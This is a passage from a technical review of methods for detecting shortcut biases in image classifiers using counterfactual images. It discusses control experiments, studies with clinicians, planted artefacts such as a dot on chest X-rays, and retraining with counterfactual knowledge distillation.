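The participants were lay people who had spent a few minutes with two invented animals. A radiologist knows which changes in a scan are medically plausible, and might dismiss an irrelevant change faster or might explain it away. The study also covers only one synthetic dataset, one pair of biases and one generator.

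Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on Two4Two would probably also do badly on photographs whose features overlap. That is reasonable for concept-based explanations, but it is less clear that counterfactual images and the plain grid would still perform about equally. Two4Two has few attributes, so 50 pictures may be enough to see which attributes vary with the score. Photographs differ in far more ways, so a sorted grid of them might be much harder to read. Counterfactual images could also be harder to read, because off-target changes are harder to prevent in photographs.

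The participants also chose from a list of five attributes, so the study doesn't test whether people would notice and name an attribute that wasn't on the list, such as the view down a receding track in the pictures of freight cars.

Sixt and colleagues called for counterfactual images that alter only relevant attributes. The generator has since improved in this respect, as Bender and colleagues designed their 2026 method to change one visual concept at a time. Another user study is needed to test whether people make fewer mistakes with such images. It would not be expensive, since Sixt and colleagues estimated in 2022 that comparing one new method with the plain grid costs about £1,400.

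### Studies with doctors

Researchers have seldom tested whether people find a classifier's bias by looking at counterfactual images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that evaluations of these images have mostly measured how small the changes are and how good the images look. In medicine, only a few user studies have asked clinicians about explanations of any kind, according to *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Kelly and colleagues did not test whether clinicians find their images useful for auditing a model, and left that to future work.

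The recent studies that involve people mostly address other questions, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2022 result. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people edited an attribute in an image and watched the explanation update, but the explanations were mock-ups, so the study couldn't show how people cope with a real generator's errors. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* is about teaching people to read X-rays.

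*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts find counterfactual photographs of the retina convincing. Ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers tried to pick the generated image out of three and succeeded 36.3% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Five ophthalmologists then looked for diabetic eye disease and graded 81% of real images and 78% of counterfactual ones correctly. The researchers had chosen counterfactuals for this second test that most people had taken for real, which favoured the counterfactuals. They did not ask anyone in either test what the classifier relied on. A counterfactual could show a convincing lesion because the classifier recognises lesions or because the diffusion model has learned to draw them.

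An older reader study by Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) came closer to comparing explanations. Two radiologists rated how confident they were that each of 240 chest X-ray predictions was correct, once with traditional attribution methods, such as heatmaps, and once with a counterfactual explanation. Half the predictions were false positives. Judging single predictions is a different task from finding a bias, since a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut.

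Two other projects used experts as auditors. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues combined generated images with the judgement of medical experts. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes a comparison of the features that melanoma classifiers use with those that dermatologists consider clinically significant. Measuring how much the images contributed would require a second group of experts who saw only ordinary photographs and the classifier's answers.

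Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, asked three pathologists to tick the features they saw in the first and last image of 52 series of altered tissue images. The classifier predicted a molecular marker of bowel cancer, and the pathologists recognised changes known to accompany that marker, such as the loss of gland structure. In the summary, a feature counts as present if even one of the three ticked it. There was also no planted bias, so the pathologists' answers could not be scored against a right answer.

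Many of the altered images also changed colour visibly, which suggested that the classifier might rely on how a hospital stains its slides. The researchers tested this by making hybrid images, some with the original tissue structure and the new staining, and others the reverse. When they edited images towards the marker, the classifier's score rose by a median of 8.9. Tissue structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and staining for 1.1, though the technique separates the two only approximately.

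So staining had a small effect, while the background in Two4Two had an effect with no consistent direction. In both cases, people could see a colour change but could not tell from the images how much it mattered to the classifier. Žigutytė and colleagues say that formal user studies comparing their images with heatmaps are an important next step.

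## Control experiments that separate real bias from artefacts

The hybrid tissue images separated the effects of staining and tissue structure, which the pathologists could not have done by eye. Control experiments can do the same for coloured digits. Suppose an auditor takes red threes, searches for small changes that make a classifier answer "seven", and finds that most of the results look greener. There are at least four possible explanations:

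- The classifier relies on colour.
- The generator ties colour to shape, because the sevens it learned from were green.
- A faint adversarial pattern changes the answer, and the new colour is incidental.
- The colour barely changes, and the viewer reads too much into a slight shift.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that holds.

| Control | Classifier relies on colour | Generator ties colour to shape | Adversarial pattern | Viewer over-reads |
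|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour a real three green by program | Answer becomes "seven" | Stays "three" | Stays "three" | Stays "three" |
| Repeat the search on a twin trained on unbiased data | Colour changes less often | Changes as often | Changes about as often | Same slight shift |
| Use a second generator, trained on randomly coloured digits | Colour still changes | Only the strokes change | No clear prediction | Shift may disappear |
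| Reset the counterfactual's colour to red | Answer returns to "three" | Stays "seven" | Stays "seven" | Stays "seven" |
| Measure the colour change | Large | Large | Any size | Small |

One control is rarely enough because several explanations may hold at once. For example, a classifier can rely on colour while the generator also ties colour to shape.

### Changing only the colour

Recolouring a real three with a program is the most direct control because it needs no generator. If the classifier still labels nearly every green copy as a three, it doesn't rely on the difference between red and green, even if the counterfactual images suggest that it does. A switch to "seven" shows that the classifier relies on colour, but not that the counterfactual images were good evidence, since an entangled generator would have produced green sevens for any classifier.

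Resetting the colour shows what changed the answer in a particular counterfactual image. If the original is *x* = *m* · *c*, the auditor can write the counterfactual as

*x̃* = *m̃* · *c̃* + *e*,

where *m̃* is the brightness of the new strokes, *c̃* is their average colour, and *e* is everything left over, including any adversarial pattern. A program can restore the old colour and keep the rest, or remove *e* and keep the new colour. The table gives invented probabilities of "seven" for three cases.

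| Image | Classifier relies on colour | Classifier uses shape only | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *m* · *c* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Original recoloured, *m* · *c̃* | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual, *m̃* · *c̃* + *e* | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour reset, *m̃* · *c* + *e* | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Leftover removed, *m̃* · *c̃* | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

In the first case, the classifier's answer depends mostly on colour and partly on the new strokes. In the second, the new strokes alone are enough to change the answer. In the third, neither the colour nor the strokes matter, and removing the leftover pattern restores the original answer.

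SCE, the search method introduced in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, uses a similar reset. It restores parts of the edited image to their original pixels during the search, and stops only when the classifier predicts the requested class with those parts restored. This keeps the edit small, but it can't separate a digit's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

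### Testing for an adversarial pattern

The leftover pattern is harder to isolate in photographs, so researchers usually check whether the edit also works on another classifier. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* uses a committee of classifiers trained on the same data and measures how often the committee's answer matches the tested classifier's. The paper describes this as an imperfect substitute for human judgement that takes fewer resources.

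The choice of the other classifier matters. Suppose the classifier under test relies on colour and labels a green three as a seven. A committee trained on randomly coloured digits would label it a three, but it would do the same if an adversarial pattern had caused the change. Its disagreement therefore can't distinguish a shortcut from an adversarial pattern. An imitating copy like Bender and Morik's is better for this because it probably shares the classifier's shortcut.

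Ordinary quality scores are a poor replacement for this check. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that these scores often rated tiny, adversarial-like changes as good counterfactuals on MNIST and on celebrity faces. All the scores worked as intended on a simpler dataset, FakeMNIST, so testing them only there would have hidden the problem.

### The twin classifier

A twin classifier has the same design as the one under test but is trained on unbiased data, such as randomly coloured digits. The auditor runs the same counterfactual search on both, with the same generator and starting images. If colour changes in 80% of the images for the original classifier and 75% for the twin, the generator or the search probably accounts for most of the changes.

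The balanced twin classifier provides a baseline, which is rarely zero. In Rodríguez and colleagues' comparison of smile classifiers, gender changed in 7–15% of the images even for the balanced classifier. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) argues that a good explanation method should show no bias for an unbiased model and show more as the bias grows. When a method falls short of this, according to the paper, it is hard to estimate an unknown bias without first establishing an unbiased baseline.

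If the counterfactuals change colour at a similar rate for both classifiers, the original classifier may still be biased, because a generator that can draw only red threes and green sevens will change the colour for either one. The auditor then has to test the original classifier another way.

The comparison also fails if anything besides the classifier changes. TCAV gave colour its maximum score of 1.0 on Goyal and colleagues' biased bars, although the network ignored colour. Colour scored 0 for another network, trained on bars with balanced colours. An auditor who compared these scores as if only the classifier had changed would have reported a bias that didn't exist. Scoring both networks on the same images might have prevented this error, and recolouring the bars would have shown that the first network ignored colour.

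The auditor should also check that the twin ignores the attribute. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding a signal, such as a hospital tag, to images that the model had not assigned to the class linked with that signal. They called a model normal if fewer than 10% of these images switched to that class, and spurious if more than 85% did.

Heatmaps would have been a poor way to tell the two kinds of model apart. On hand X-rays with the tag, the two kinds produced heatmaps with a similarity of 0.51 to 0.68, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score below 0.1.

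Unbiased data for training a twin classifier are easy to make with digits but rarely available for photographs. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a partial substitute. Its search for images that would change a gender classifier's answer tended to turn women's hair black and men's hair blond. The researchers then removed all blonde women from the classifier's training data and repeated the search.

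With blonde women removed from the training data, hair colour seemed to matter less for a woman's portrait, which is consistent with the earlier classifier having relied on it. For a man's portrait, the search still eventually produced blond hair. This was unexpected, because every blond person left in the data was a man, so blond hair should not have made the classifier answer "female". The generator or the search may have introduced it. But the paper shows only one series of images for each portrait, and removing blonde women reverses the link between hair colour and gender instead of breaking it.

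### A second generator

A second generator is most useful if it was trained on different data. Suppose an auditor replaces a generator trained on the biased digits with one trained on randomly coloured digits. If the threes still turn green as they are edited towards "seven", the colour change is unlikely to come from entanglement. Two generators trained on the same biased digits could both produce the colour change because they share a fault.

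Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect of blond hair with two generators. At all five levels of bias they tried, the estimate from flipped real photographs was within about 0.01 of StarGAN's, so a fault in only one generator is unlikely.

Kelly and colleagues' method, which alters pixel values without a generator, could serve as the second method. It gives the same result every time, so chance differences between runs can't explain a finding. It also lets the user confine the edit to one region, so an auditor who suspects a mark in the corner of a scan could check whether changing only that corner changes the classifier's answer.

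### Measuring what the viewer sees

To check whether the viewer has read too much into a slight shift, the auditor needs to measure it. For digits, a program can average the colour of the strokes before and after the edit, then apply the same shift to the original image. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, the colour shift alone can't explain its new answer on the counterfactual. For most other attributes, an observer network has to measure the shift, as in the Two4Two study, where some participants blamed a background change about a tenth the size of the colour change.

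The observer should also measure attributes that were supposed to stay the same. Using more than one observer is safer, since each makes its own mistakes.

In *CPathOGen*, Singhal and Rai (2026) checked their generated images of breast tissue before using them to test classifiers. Their generator lets the user set the number and position of cells, the shape of their nuclei, and the colour of the stain. They ran three separate cell-detection programs on the images, and the rank correlation between the requested and detected number of cells was 0.91 to 0.95. The correlation was about zero when they paired each request with a random real image instead.

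One of the three programs had also labelled the generator's training data and picked the best of eight images for each request, so agreement from the other two is better evidence. The choice of image did not depend on the tested classifiers, so it could not favour images that changed their predictions.

Singhal and Rai also rotated the images, which should not affect the type of tumour. Rotation changed the predicted type in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the brightness of the stain did so in 35–39% of cases, 10 to 22 percentage points more often than rotation in the same model. Stain brightness therefore seems to affect the predictions, but reporting its effect without the rotation figures would overstate it. Rotation gives a baseline for how unstable the models are but doesn't account for errors in the generator. Singhal and Rai acknowledge that properties their generator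 doesn't control may change along with the requested one.

### Two diagnostic tests for the generator

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests for a generator when the true effect of an attribute is unknown. Each test uses a concept whose effect is roughly known in advance.

The positive-effect test treats the label itself as the concept. For example, the generator turns a three into a seven, and the classifier scores both images. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, its scores should differ a lot. If they hardly differ, the generator may have failed to learn what the digits look like.

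On coloured digits, the average change in probability across the ten classes was 0.152, compared with 0.2 if every prediction had switched completely from one digit to another. The shortfall may come from the classifier rather than the generator. If the classifier relies partly on colour and associates red with threes, it will still give a red seven some probability of being a three.

The null-effect test, which epidemiologists call a negative control, measures the effect of a concept that should have none. Goyal and colleagues gave each image a dummy attribute with probability 0.5, regardless of its digit. Because the attribute is unrelated to the label, flipping it should not change the classifier's output. The measured effect was 0.003. The smallest effect they estimated for colour was about 20 times as large, so random error in the generator can't explain the colour results.

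Goyal and colleagues warn that passing both tests doesn't prove an estimate correct, while failing either one suggests that it is probably substantially wrong. For example, suppose an entangled generator always draws threes in red and sevens in green, and the classifier uses only shape. Changing the label changes the digit, so the generator passes the positive-effect test. The dummy is unrelated to colour and shape, so flipping it changes nothing and the generator passes the null-effect test too. But when asked for a green three, the generator can draw a green seven, and the resulting change in the classifier's output would wrongly look like colour bias.

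A harder null test would use an attribute that correlates with the label in the generator's training data but that the classifier is known to ignore. Colour is such an attribute for a twin classifier trained on randomly coloured digits. If the twin's predictions change greatly when the generator changes a digit's colour, the generator has failed the test.

Goyal and colleagues report results from the two tests only for the coloured digits, where their estimates were already close to the true effect. One of their estimates for the coloured bars was 0.04 instead of 0.39, but without test results for the bars, we can't tell whether the tests would have caught that error.

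### A black dot on chest X-rays

Researchers can sometimes plant an artefact in natural images so that they know the correct answer in advance. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) added a black dot to the centre of chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia. The dot had a radius of 9 pixels and covered about a thousandth of each 512 × 512 image.

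According to the paper's text, 90% of the sick patients' X-rays had the dot, but the counts in its table work out to 78% of the sick patients' X-rays and 10% of the healthy patients'. By those counts, a classifier that used only the dot would be right about 85% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues trained one classifier in the standard way and another with GroupDRO, a method designed to perform well on every combination of disease and dot. The GroupDRO classifier did better on sick patients without the dot and healthy people with it, as expected if the standard classifier had learned the shortcut. They then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that turn sick images into healthy ones and vice versa. The classifier guided this training, and each edit had to be reversible.

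With the standard classifier, the counterfactual images changed the dot and mostly left the lungs alone. When the CycleGAN altered a healthy person's X-ray to look sick, it sometimes enlarged the dot. With the GroupDRO classifier, the dot stayed almost the same and the changes appeared in the lungs, where pneumonia shows up as brighter areas.

To measure this difference, Kumar and colleagues trained a separate network *d* to detect the dot, and calculated

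SCLS = | *d*(*x*) − *d*(*x*_cf) |,

where *x* is the original X-ray and *x*_cf the counterfactual. The average was 0.80 for the standard classifier and 0.12 for the GroupDRO one. Other common scores barely differed. The structural similarity between the original and edited images, for example, was 98.0% and 98.4%.

The GroupDRO classifier serves as an approximate control, although it learned from the same biased X-rays. However, Kumar and colleagues trained a new generator for each classifier, so the comparison changes both the classifier and the generator. Training also rewarded the generators for making "healthy" images that looked like real healthy X-rays, most of which have no dot, so they could have learned to remove the dot whatever the classifier relied on. GroupDRO's low score suggests that this mostly didn't happen, which makes the standard classifier's shortcut the best explanation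 for the 0.80.

Because a program had added the dot, the researchers could also measure its effect directly by running each classifier on the same X-ray with and without it, then compare that effect with what the counterfactual images suggested. SCLS can't replace this check, because it measures how much the dot changed in the image, not how much the dot affected the diagnosis.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with real medical devices. They selected X-rays so that about 91% of patients with fluid around the lungs had a visible device, compared with 9% of healthy people. The scores were 0.76 for the standard classifier and 0.22 for GroupDRO. These scores are less certain because the network that detected devices had an AUC of only 0.82, compared with 1.0 for the dot, and no program can recover exactly what was behind a real pacemaker.

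### From planted artefacts to subtle biases

Real shortcuts can look very different from a black dot, which is small, dark and always in the same place. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 features of patients, scanners and scanning procedures in a breast MRI dataset. The two strongest spurious signals were the scanner's magnetic field strength, which affects the whole image, and scan orientation.

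Researchers can also plant less obvious artefacts. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds either a small square or faint noise across the whole image. The noise is meant to imitate the effects of scanners, and it had to be amplified in the paper's illustration to be visible.

If a classifier has learned that faint noise indicates disease, a faithful counterfactual image would change only the noise, and a viewer would find it hard to tell this real bias from an adversarial example. A diffusion model might also filter out the noise and hide the shortcut. Testing the edit on a second classifier trained to imitate the first could help, since it would probably respond to the same noise.

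Tests of other explanation methods suggest that success with visible artefacts doesn't carry over to subtle ones. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV, like heatmaps, performed poorly on a blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it. They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants clearly rejected the biased models only when they knew about the possible shortcut and saw TCAV's results rather than another explanation.

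*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found, by contrast, that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, even if nobody knows the signal beforehand. Both results can be true, since people may fail to notice information that a statistical test can extract.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* offers a more direct comparison for counterfactual images. It tested four search methods on ordinary smiling faces, on faces with a planted copyright tag linked to smiling, and on tissue images in which all the tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy samples from another. The table shows what percentage of the images that changed the classifier's answer also changed the answer of an independently trained copy.

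| Method | Smiles | Smiles with planted tag | Tumours linked to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 98.0 | 55.9 | 29.2 |
| DiME | 91.0 | 12.4 | 44.6 |
| FastDiME | 78.0 | 14.8 | 60.0 |
| SCE | 92.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

ACE did much better than DiME and FastDiME on the planted tag, but worse than both on the tissue images. Someone who chose among these three by testing them on the tag would have picked the worst one for the hospital bias. SCE did well on both, although the test may favour it because it also uses an imitation of the classifier during its search.

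The way researchers plant a bias can also make it easier to find. Bender and colleagues used the dictionary direction for water jets to select their fireboat pictures, and their method later ranked that same direction first. They describe this result as a check on the ranking, not a discovery. A natural shortcut may not match any single direction in the dictionary.

A method that misses an obvious planted artefact is unlikely to find a subtle one, but finding a planted artefact is mainly evidence that the method can find similar ones. An auditor who suspects a scanner effect should therefore plant faint noise rather than a black dot, link it to the label about as strongly as the suspected bias is, and use the same generator and search as in the real audit. Planting the noise at several strengths would also show how faint a shortcut can be before the method misses it.

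## Retraining on counterfactual images as a test of the diagnosis

An auditor who suspects a natural shortcut has no known answer to check the finding against, but can test it by retraining the classifier. If the classifier relies on the shortcut, training it not to should make it more accurate on images where the shortcut misleads it.

Suppose counterfactual images suggest that a classifier labels green threes as sevens because nearly all its training sevens were green. The auditor adds green threes to the training data, labels them "three" and retrains the classifier. If the diagnosis is right, accuracy should rise on real green threes and change little on red ones, which the classifier already got right. If the classifier never used colour, the added green threes should make little difference.

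The final measurement uses real images. This is an advantage over the corrections made with counterfactual alignment, which were evaluated with the same score they minimised. But the test set needs enough real images in which the usual link between shortcut and label doesn't hold.

### A teacher sorts the counterfactuals

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, turned this idea into a procedure, known as CFKD. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.)

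The idea came from toxicology, where experts test whether a chemical harms the ovaries of rats by counting follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, at two stages of growth. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg, and a growing one has more. Heatmaps suggested that a detection model wasn't using these layers, but they didn't show what it used instead. Counterfactual images for a classifier trained on the same kind of data changed the follicle's size, which was a shortcut because growing follicles are usually larger.

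*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) develops the procedure further. Its example is a classifier for blond hair whose training data contain few blond men.

1. For each image, a diffusion-based search looks for a small change that gives the classifier another answer. Starting from a blond woman, it looks for a picture that the classifier labels "not blond".
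2. A teacher, who may be a person or another model, compares the two pictures. If the hair has turned dark, the counterfactual is true. If the woman has become a blond man, it is false, because the classifier changed its answer although the hair is still blond.
3. The false counterfactuals go into the training data with their original label, so the blond man counts as "blond". The true ones are discarded.
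4. The developers retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.
5. The search makes new counterfactuals from validation images, and the teacher judges those too. The share that the teacher accepts as true is called the feedback accuracy. After several rounds, the developers keep the version of the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy.

The 2023 version also added the true counterfactuals with their new labels. Delzer and Bender explain that it is better to discard them because they usually belong to groups that are already large, so adding them would increase the imbalance.

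Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor measure of whether retraining has removed a bias, because the validation images usually share it. In 2023, Bender and colleagues altered portraits so that those of blond people differed in brightness from the rest. As they retrained the classifier, its validation accuracy fell, while accuracy on unbiased images and feedback accuracy both rose.

The teacher also filters out the false signs of bias that an entangled generator can produce. Suppose a classifier uses only shape, and the search turns a red three into a green seven. The teacher classifies the new image as a seven and discards it, so the image isn't added to the training data to correct a colour bias that the classifier doesn't have.

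Feedback accuracy does not detect the opposite error, in which the classifier uses only colour. The same generator again produces green sevens, the teacher accepts all of them, and feedback accuracy is perfect although the classifier ignores shape. Bender and colleagues describe this failure as swapping the majority groups with each other. They chose the search method SCE partly because it avoids the problem.

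### Five biased datasets

The 2025 experiments used five datasets:

- **Squares:** The classifier has to tell whether a small square is dark or bright. The brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiles:** The opacity of a copyright tag pasted onto each face is linked to smiling.
- **Blond hair:** Hair colour is linked to gender.
- **Hospital slides:** The classifier looks for cancer in tissue images, and the hospital that made the slide is linked to the diagnosis.
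- **Follicles:** The dataset has 1,507 images, and a rule based on size alone would classify 82% of them correctly.

For the first four, the researchers used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label. With balanced classes, the shortcut therefore matches the label in 98% of images.

The score is the average group accuracy, which is the mean of the classifier's accuracies on four groups of test images, one for each combination of class and shortcut. A classifier that used only the shortcut would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, for a score of 50%.

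The researchers compared CFKD with five other methods. Plain diffusion augmentation adds images that a diffusion model has altered at random, without guidance from the classifier. GroupDRO trains the classifier to do better on its worst-performing group. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a subset with groups of equal size. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate which direction in the network's activations represents the shortcut. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to it.

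| Dataset | No correction | Diffusion augmentation | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Hospital slides | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

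CFKD scored highest on every dataset except the hospital slides. Bender and colleagues point out that it was at a disadvantage, because the last four of its competitors received perfect labels showing which images had the shortcut. But in most of these experiments CFKD's teacher was an oracle classifier trained on a larger dataset without the artificial bias, and the other methods had no such help.

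Counterfactual images made after retraining also fit the diagnosis. The search had originally changed the background, the copyright tag, the make-up or the follicle's size, but after retraining it changed the square, the mouth, the hair or the granulosa cells. The retrained classifier serves as a control, because if the generator alone had caused the original changes, they should still have appeared.

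### Eight training images in a group

Delzer and Bender compared most of these methods again in 2026, in conditions meant to resemble medical practice, where images are scarce and the bias can be very strong. For every dataset except the follicle dataset, they used 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of images in both classes. Two of the four groups (blond men, for example) then have eight training and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed, so only one group is that small.

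They ran a single round of CFKD, made four counterfactuals per image and retrained only the classifier's last layer. The table compares CFKD with the best of the other methods. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy.

| Setting | No correction | Best other method | CFKD | Worst group before | Worst group after CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 (RR-ClArC) | 94.5 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
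| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 (RR-ClArC) | 91.5 | 12.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 (RR-ClArC) | 79.6 | 7.3 | 51.2 |
| Smiles, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 (RR-ClArC) | 86.6 | 1.0 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 (RR-ClArC) | 79.1 | 38.2 | 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 (RR-ClArC) | 87.2 | 40.6 | 67.9 |
| Slides, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 (RR-ClArC) | 78.7 | 9.2 | 45.9 |
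| Slides, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 (DFR) | 75.4 | 42.1 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 (DFR) | 83.9 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine settings. Worst-group accuracy is more relevant to the diagnosis because it shows whether the classifier improved where the shortcut had misled it. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight settings, often by a lot.

The paper isn't an independent replication, although it is presented as a reproducibility study. Bender is an author of both papers on CFKD, and Delzer is an author of the 2025 one. In the five settings that the 2025 and 2026 papers share, CFKD's scores are identical to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs. The four asymmetric settings are the new evidence. Some of the other scores in the shared settings changed. The uncorrected follicle classifier rose from 65.9% to 72.5% and DFR from 73.3%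 to 82.7%, which cut CFKD's lead over its best competitor in that setting from 4.1 points to 1.2.

The small groups also made it hard to choose between versions of a classifier. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. The uncorrected slide classifier had an average group accuracy of 75.0% on the symmetric validation set and 55.3% on the test set. Someone who tries hundreds of settings will probably find one that gets both images right by luck. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC were most at risk of this because they have many settings to tune. For asymmetric blond hair, applying P-ClArC near the start of the network gave better validation results than applying it in the middle, but worse test results.

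CFKD avoids the problem by using feedback accuracy, which doesn't require anyone to know the groups. It does require a reliable teacher.

### When retraining doesn't help

On the asymmetric slides, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst group. Delzer and Bender found nothing obviously wrong with the counterfactual images. Some changed the cells and others mainly the colour, as expected from a classifier that used both. Delzer and Bender couldn't explain the failure, and note that without expert knowledge it is hard to judge what a good counterfactual of such a slide should look like.

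The failure is not evidence that the classifier ignored the hospital. In 2025, Bender and colleagues repeated the procedure on the symmetric slides with other search methods. ACE left the score at 55.3%, FastDiME lowered it to 50.8%, and DiME lowered it to 48.4%, but SCE raised it to 78.7%. All four methods were tested on the same dataset with the same planted bias, so the three failures must have come from the repair.

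The outcome can also vary between runs of one method. Bender and Morik measure what they call the gain, the share of the missing accuracy that retraining recovers:

gain = (*A*_after − *A*_before) / (100 − *A*_before),

where *A* is the average group accuracy in percent. Going from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares is a gain of 43.4/48.9, or 89%. When Bender and colleagues ran ACE on the squares four times for their 2026 paper, the average gain was 38.8% and the standard deviation was also 38.8 points. An auditor who ran it once could easily have seen no improvement.

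Other repairs also fail for mundane reasons. In most of Delzer and Bender's settings, DFR used only 32 images for retraining. The classifier had usually memorised all of them already, so there was almost nothing left to correct.

### Other reasons for an improvement

*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) makes the diagnosis before retraining. It concludes that if the classifier changes its answer and the teacher doesn't, the classifier must be relying on a spurious correlation. This conclusion is too strong, because a faint adversarial pattern would have the same effect.

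Retraining helps rule out such patterns. Bender and colleagues argue that an edit without visible meaning teaches the classifier nothing, so it shouldn't improve accuracy on real, balanced images.

The classifier may have improved because retraining targeted the diagnosed shortcut, or because it saw more images. Plain diffusion augmentation partly tests this. It added 11.8 points on the smiles, compared with 28.3 for CFKD, so extra images alone may account for a good part of that improvement. On the squares it added only 3.8 points, compared with 43.4 for CFKD. On the other three datasets its scores exactly match the uncorrected classifier's. Extra images may have had no effect there, or the procedure may have kept the original classifier because no retrained version looked better.

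As another control, the 2025 experiments included a teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. On squares with a weaker correlation of 0.6, the classifier did no better than guessing after training with this teacher, while an oracle, a human and a program that checked which pixels had changed all improved it. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the additional images. But a random teacher also adds wrongly labelled images to the training data. The result shows that wrong labels do harm, but not how much correctly labelled images unrelated to the shortcut would help.

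CFKD also improved classifiers when the planted correlation was zero. The 2025 paper attributes this to other, unidentified shortcuts. Delzer and Bender found some likely candidates when they grouped heatmaps by similarity to find the planted shortcuts automatically. On the slides, the grouping picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images, all without cancer. On the blond-hair images, it often followed background colour instead of gender. With only 1,000 images, such links can arise by chance.

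Retraining could raise the score by correcting a reliance on background colour, and an auditor could wrongly take the improvement as confirming a diagnosis of gender bias. The improvement could also come from the oracle's better general knowledge of the task. False counterfactuals are images on which the classifier and the oracle disagree, and training the classifier on the more accurate oracle's labels should raise the score, whatever caused the disagreement.

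A placebo would be a more informative control than a random teacher. The auditor could add the same number of correctly labelled images, edited to change an attribute unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the background behind a blond woman. If these raised accuracy on blond men as much as images of blond men did, the improvement would not be evidence of gender bias.

### Who can act as the teacher

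An oracle is convenient for experiments but rarely available in practice. As Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023, an oracle has to learn from data without the bias, and anyone who had such data would train the classifier on them instead.

The teacher also must not rely on the shortcut. An oracle teacher that had learned the same shortcut would label false counterfactuals as true, and the resulting high feedback accuracy would hide the bias.

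A person can be the teacher when no oracle exists. In the 2023 experiment with portraits of different brightness, human judgements worked about as well as the oracle's. The person only has to say whether the hair is still blond, which is much easier than noticing that the picture is slightly brighter. The change was hard to see in some of those portraits, but retraining on such images clearly improved the classifier, so a repair can succeed without anyone identifying the shortcut.

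Subtle changes to the intended feature are more dangerous. If an edit removes the few granulosa cells that make a follicle "growing" and the teacher doesn't notice, the image enters the training data with the wrong label. In the 2023 follicle experiment, the researchers were the only available teachers. After three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each, the edits changed the granulosa cells instead of the follicle's size, but the researchers had no unbiased dataset to measure accuracy on.

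The 2026 method of Bender and colleagues saves effort because a person judges all the edits to one visual concept together instead of one by one. On the squares, this worked as well as an oracle that judged each image, with gains of 80.1% and 79.2%. On blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions were less well separated and one wrong decision affects every image in the group.

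### Where the accuracy improves

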